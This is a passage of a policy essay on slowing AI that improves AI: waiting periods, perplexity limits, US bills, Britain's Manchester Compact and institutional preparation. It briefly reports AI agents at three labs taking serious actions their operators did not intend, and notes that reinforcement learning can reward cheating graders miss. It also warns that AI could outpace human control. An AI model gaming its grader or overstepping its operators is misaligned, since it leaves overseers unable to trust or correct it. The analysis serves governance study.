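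Parekh compares the power to block training to requiring a licence to train, since the government could use that power without evidence of imminent danger. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. That would improve on ad hoc restrictions, but it would still be hard to decide what evidence justifies blocking a model that does not yet exist.

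Evaluators would work inside the companies to check compliance, much as bank supervisors do in banks. They could see whether a company was using a model for forbidden research, which tests of a finished model could not reveal. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But access alone does not let the public check an evaluator's conclusions, as the redactions in METR's report showed.

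In September, Amodei considered two ways to control the pace: limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research, or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. A limit on computing power would be easier to measure but would gradually become less effective as methods improve.

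### What a waiting period would achieve

The most specific of the five principles is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose that each model does the research for its successor, and that this work takes *d* days. With a waiting period of *w* days, a company can produce at most 365 / (*w* + *d*) generations of models a year:

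| Waiting period | Generations a year if each takes 90 days to build | Generations a year if each takes 30 days to build |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The wait therefore has a larger effect as research gets faster. Even if AI could build its successor in a day, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year. The limit could stop a runaway loop, though each generation could still be a large step forward.

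At today's pace the effect is much smaller, because a company can keep using its previous model while it waits. If research goes *u* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the wait costs the company this many days of work at the new model's pace:

*w* × (1 − 1/*u*)

If a company waits 60 days to use a new model that makes research 1.2 times as fast, it loses ten days. If the model doubles the pace of research, the company loses 30.

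Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The exact figures depend on the model, but the basic reasoning is sound. A wait causes little delay because the previous AI system is only slightly worse than the new one. The wait alone would therefore provide only a fraction of the year or two that Amodei wants. Most of the rest would have to come from blocking AI systems that lack adequate safeguards, and those safeguards could take much longer than 60 days to develop.

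As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier in research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The delay helped it move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

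The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI reaches a critical level of capability six model generations after full self-improvement starts. The waits would then delay that point by at most 84 days, and by less if the company continues its research with older models. He compares Anthropic's proposal to driving a little slower through thick fog near a cliff, when the driver should stop.

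A legal waiting period would also need definitions of "significantly more capable" and of safety work. If only a large improvement counted as significant, a company could make several small ones and never have to wait. The exemption for safety work could be hard to enforce, because a tool that finds faults in training code might make training both safer and faster. Evaluators could read the logs of what the model did, but they would still have to judge the purpose of that work.

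The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed that companies be required to release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research. This would keep publicly available models from falling far behind the ones companies have internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, worries that the rule would create bad incentives. For example, a company might release a dangerous model early so that it could use it for research.

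### OpenAI's limits and the problem with perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. Chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. Companies could raise these limits as they became more confident in their safeguards, or as people became more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman argue people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if its goals were perfectly aligned with theirs. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

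Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested using perplexity to set the limits. Laboratories would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. A company can measure perplexity during pretraining, before the model has learned to work as an agent, so it could in principle stop before creating a dangerous version of the model.

The proposal sets a trigger and a consequence but names no one to enforce them. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman propose no role for government, while Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which Altman and Brockman said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause shows that the company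 can stop temporarily, but it could also decide by itself when to start again.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. That 15.5-point gap is about a year of progress at Anthropic's pace before October 2025, and a limit on pretraining loss would have missed all of it.

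If laboratories could no longer improve pretraining, they would probably do more reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan warns that this might be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can reward cheating that the grader does not detect.

Each company also measures the loss on its own code, so losses of 0.76 at OpenAI and 0.76 at Anthropic are not comparable. A company that wanted to stay below a limit could choose code that is harder to predict. An independent body could prevent this by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. For example, one model might split a 4,000-character text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.9 per token, while another splits it into 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. Both have a total loss of 900, or 0.225 per character, so they predict the text equally well.

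A shared test would make the scores comparable, but it still would not measure what models gain from later training. Mowshowitz supports using perplexity as one of several measures, which seems the most reasonable role for it. A high score on any of them could trigger closer scrutiny, so that a company could not avoid the limit by moving its efforts to another stage of training.

### Bills in Congress

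Members of Congress have made three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. But by then, the company could already have spent months using the model to build its successor. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on the pace of AI research would depend heavily on when the regulator used its power to block a model.

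The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, deals most directly with automated research. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could examine unreleased models. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, without waiting for a company to decide that it had crossed its own threshold.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to 864, or more than five months of full-time work. Unless the trend slows, the regulator would first supervise models very different from the ones lawmakers had in mind.

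None of the three is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Parekh points out that a bill would still need the president's signature. If Congress does not pass a bill before the new session, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree, as a first step, that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction.

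Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The announcement does not set a level of capability at which countries must act, or a penalty for breaking the agreement.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. A compact could therefore set common principles and perhaps a way to share information about incidents, while national governments would keep the power to stop a training run. Britain may not have such a power soon, because Burnham indicated that the international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

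### Do the companies want rules that help them?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

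Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would not have to comply. The waiting period could hurt the leader most, because it would give rivals time to catch up. Capability thresholds carry more risk of regulatory capture, because a leading company could persuade the regulator to require safeguards it already has, while a company approaching the frontier might need a year to build them. Giving the decision to a government agency does not remove this risk if the agency depends on the leading companies for technical advice.

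Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and does not want the industry to police itself. The November plan partly addresses the concern about self-policing by giving the power to a government agency. OpenAI's proposal does not, because the companies would agree on the limits and measure their own compliance.

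Anthropic can argue that it voluntarily accepted a disadvantage by delaying its next model six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to do the company much harm.

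Anthropic chose a wait of 14 days, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone. The prisoner's dilemma explains why, since a company that waits alone could lose its lead. This supports the case for a binding rule and shows that companies are likely to do little without one.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks why Anthropic needs to lead the race. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field and that a company in second place can still have some influence. Amodei says Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but does not show that the safer practices have reduced the danger more than the race has increased it.

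### Rivals abroad

Limits on automated AI research in the United States could let China catch up. Parekh reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Amodei responds that this lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that tighter export controls on chips can help preserve it.

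This argument is persuasive only for a short delay. The 126 days in Gould and Bostock's model would fit within a six-month lead if Chinese companies did not also speed up, but a slowdown of one or two years would not. To get the time Amodei wants without losing the lead, the United States would need either much more effective export controls or an agreement with China.

These two approaches may also conflict, since China may be less willing to let inspectors into its laboratories while the United States is trying to deny those laboratories chips. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, but a hotline cannot be used to verify how fast a laboratory is training its models. Amodei acknowledges that verification is difficult, and none of the proposals explains how it would work in an uncooperative country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding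 the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated the barriers to controlling the technology.

### The cost of delay and the lack of a measure

Slower progress could also delay medical treatments and other benefits, which is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a general pause. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A waiting period would delay these benefits relatively little, because it restricts only research on more capable AI and doctors could still use the new model. Blocking a model's release or training would delay them more, and whether the extra safety is worth the delay depends on the size of a risk that nobody can estimate well.

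The lack of an agreed measure of progress matters more for some proposals than for others. A ban on releasing a model that can help people make biological weapons needs only a good test of that ability. A waiting period needs a way to decide whether a new model is significantly better than the last one, which existing indices can do roughly. A legal limit on how fast capabilities may grow, like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft, needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. No such scale exists, and a company accused of breaking the limit could reasonably argue that it was within the limit on another index.

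## Preparing governments and other institutions for faster progress

Governments can prepare for faster progress without agreeing on how to measure it or whether to slow it down. Hospitals need protection from AI-assisted hackers even if AI research never speeds up again, and officials need to understand the models they are trying to regulate. But some preparations take years, and AI could change a lot before officials finish them.

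### A century of change in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century's worth of new technology within ten years, while people would still take about as long to make decisions as they do now. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI grows hundreds of times faster than the world's research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. If AI one day did as much research as all people together, and its output then grew tenfold in a year while people's grew by 4%, total research effort would be about 5.5 times as large.

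To show how faster progress would affect decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have been over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide in 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. Fixed schedules also slow institutions down. In 2020 the American medicines regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

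A tenfold speed-up would require AI that can replace human researchers, and current agents are still poor at open-ended research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept, as Jones does, that fields that depend on experiments would speed up less. A company that improves its models twice as fast falls far short of this scenario, but the argument about decisions applies to smaller speed-ups too. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, expressed the same worry about how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

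### What cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work other than making AI safe can wait if AI will soon be much more capable than people. For example, searching for new drugs by hand achieves little if AI will soon search much faster.

By their test, people should prepare now for a problem if it will arrive, or the best chance to solve it will pass, before AI can help solve it. They should also do whatever would make AI's help arrive sooner or reach more of those who need it.

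An attempt to seize power is one problem that could arrive early. A small group could use moderately advanced AI to take over a country, and would then control any better AI that might have helped to remove the group. Other opportunities disappear because institutions are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians also serve for years, so the people who make the most important decisions may already be in office when progress speeds up.

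Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future power and resources to a one-in-five chance of having all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have little reason to share.

The test depends on guesses about when AI will be able to help with each problem, and people who disagree about the pace of AI progress will guess differently. The answer is clearest for preparations with long fixed delays, such as training specialists or setting up an inspectorate. If these take three years, a government that expects to need them in three to ten years has to start now.

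### Adapting after a capability has spread

Rules for leading AI companies become less effective as more people can build similar models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt as well, by reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

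They divide the ways of adapting into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose criminals start using AI to attack hospitals' computers. Governments could avoid some attacks by agreeing to prosecute hackers across borders, which makes attacking riskier. Hospitals could defend themselves by repairing flaws in their software. Backup systems and practised recovery plans would remedy the damage from attacks that succeed. Remedies are especially valuable when progress is unpredictable, because backup systems work whether or not anyone foresaw how the attackers would get in.

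Adaptation is a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and measure whether it works. This can be very slow, as when society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. Institutions have much less time to adapt to AI. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of hacking tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of this trend. Even at the five-month doubling rate, the tasks would become eight times as long during a 15-month government cycle.

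Software repair is an example of how adaptation can keep up with AI progress. A new model may find thousands of flaws that attackers could use, so defenders want to repair as many as possible before attackers get a similar model. Models that anyone can download are a particular concern because users can cheaply remove their safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that two recent such models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

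If software owners repair half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, the share still open after *w* months is

2^(−*w*/*h*)

If *h* is three months, attackers would find 16% of the flaws still open after eight months, the middle of the old range, and 28% after five and a half months, the middle of the new range. To get back to 16%, owners would have to repair half of the remaining flaws every two months instead of every three. Giving defenders the model two months before its release would help almost as much, leaving 18% open.

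These figures are optimistic because owners never update some machines, so the last flaws take much longer to repair than the first. Defenders also get the full gap only if the company's safeguards stop attackers from using the closed model. But the example shows that a government can make up for a shorter warning by speeding up repairs. Patching was already the bottleneck after Mythos Preview, so extra money would help most there. Much of this work falls to ordinary businesses. In April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI was becoming able to find weaknesses that only rare experts could find before.

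### Speeding up protective uses of AI

Developers can also change the order in which AI abilities arrive. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for speeding up the applications that would most help people deal with AI's dangers. Some, such as forecasting systems and assistants that explain a fast-moving crisis, would help people foresee problems and understand what is happening. Others, such as automated negotiation, would help laboratories and countries reach agreements. A third group would address particular risks, for example by automating safety research or protecting models from theft.

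Developing a protective tool a few months sooner could matter a great deal if the tool is then ready just before the danger arrives instead of just after. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest gathering specialised training data, writing well-defined questions for AI to answer and building software that helps models with the task. Work on forecasting should also begin early because officials will want to see a good record before they trust a system's predictions, and building that record takes time however good the model is.

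The main worry about this strategy is that work on useful applications might speed up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) replies that some applications, such as negotiation tools, have little to do with the core of AI progress. That answer is good for those tools but weaker for automated safety research, because an agent that can design experiments to find out why a model lies might also be good at designing ones that make the model more capable.

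AI may also help safety research less than capabilities research, as Chan and colleagues worry. If it made capabilities research twice as fast and safety research 1.3 times as fast, a company would have to put about 54% more effort into safety for it to keep pace (2 / 1.3 = 1.54). This assumes that the extra effort is as productive as the existing effort.

AISI warned the prime minister in a letter on 29 November that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

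Government officials also need access to AI tools. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Governments could agree confidentiality terms with the developers, change their purchasing rules and start training staff. These steps require little new technology, but they take time, so it would be better to start before a crisis.

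### What Britain has built

Britain set up AISI in 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. AISI was the first state-backed organisation of its kind. It will get another £120 million to test new systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

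Even with funding, AISI still depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The UK government said in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary cooperation.

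Parliament has had trouble reaching the institute as well. In July the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked for a meeting with AISI, but nobody confirmed the request until September. A two-month delay is ordinary for a government body, but METR found that AI's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

When Burnham called for the Manchester Compact, he also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, so this one could settle disputes between departments more quickly than officials could. It will cover AI's opportunities as well as its risks. The committee is too new to judge, and it will need good information from AISI and the companies to use its authority.

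The Prime Minister's Office also said that the autumn Budget had provided £500 million for testing AI, improving cyber defences and protecting public services, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The Treasury's plans include £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find flaws in important computer systems and £60 million for AI-based cyber defence. Two pilots of this approach have already helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential flaws in the government's own systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But the new centre will mostly add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws if it finds them faster than the systems' owners can fix them.

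Another £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits to use their models. This gives the laboratory much more computing than it could otherwise afford, but makes part of Britain's defence against AI dependent on the companies that build it.

Britain's emergency planning is less advanced. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI took serious actions that their operators had not intended. In October the government was still working out how to respond to such incidents, which it said could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies it usually plans for. It was also considering how organisations should report near misses. As of early December it had not published a plan for incidents involving agents, though a national plan for cyber defence is due on 9 December. None of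 the measures it announced in October and November sets up a standing team to forecast AI progress for ministers. The closest measure provides £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry.

The pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has promised only to review whether the rules should cover its own services, even though hackers, apparently using AI, attacked the Department for Work and Pensions in late November.

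### The costs and dangers of preparing

Preparation can waste money if the expected speed-up never comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of it costs little, and compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after seeing smoke. The strength of this reply depends on each measure's costs and benefits. Suppose a £10 million emergency plan would save £200 million by preventing a tenth of the damage from a £2 billion incident. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of such an incident is above 5%. A £100 million programme with the same benefit would need a chance above 50%, unless it had other uses. The biological laboratory, for example, could also help detect natural outbreaks.

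Emergency powers are riskier than emergency plans. A government that expects a crisis to unfold within hours may want the power to shut down data centres or take control of a company's models without asking a court or parliament. It could then use the same power against critics or rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could use AI to seize power, which strengthens this objection. Their argument about timing suggests a partial answer: agreeing on the limits before anyone knows who will hold the power. A law could require a parliamentary vote within days and make the powers expire automatically. These checks would slow the government down a little, but they would be much harder to introduce during a crisis.

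Governments also need a rule for deciding when a crisis has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI having automated half of the work of machine-learning researchers. This would help if progress came in many small steps, none of which seemed alarming by itself. But whether AI has passed such a threshold depends on the measure. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was well over half in May, but the share of research and development work it "led" was still far below half in August. The definition would have to be unambiguous for a trigger that activates emergency powers, though not for one that starts a review.

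A more basic objection is that general administrative competence matters more than special plans for AI. A department that takes a year to install a software update will be vulnerable however well it forecasts AI progress. Much of MacAskill and Moorhouse's advice is about ordinary administration, such as paying experts more and no longer rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. The objection is largely right about cyber defence, where the hardest part is often routine maintenance. But a ministry would also need people who know how AI agents fail and access to unreleased models, and good administration alone doesn't provide these.

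### Measures that pay off at any pace

Faster software repair is worth paying for under all three views of AI's effect on research. People who expect the speed-up to compound think defenders will soon have even less warning. Those who stress bottlenecks can support faster repair because existing models are already dangerous enough. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham told MPs that organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Better detection may explain some of the rise. Even people who distrust every measure of AI progress can see that software needs repairing. Backups and recovery drills are useful for the same reasons and also protect against fires, floods and ordinary mistakes.

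Training officials to use AI is also a safe choice. If progress is fast, they will need the tools to keep up, and if organisations adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, training removes one cause of the delay. Better access for testers and prompt incident reporting would give early warning to people who expect progress to compound, and give sceptics some of the evidence they say is missing.

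The case for other measures depends much more on how fast AI progresses. Emergency powers to stop a training run, or an agreement between countries to share the benefits of superintelligence, make most sense to people who think the speed-up will compound. Governments can still draft such measures now, since drafting takes few resources, and wait for stronger evidence before bringing them into force. Planning for incidents involving AI agents does not require that evidence, because the summer's incidents already involved models that nobody considers superintelligent.
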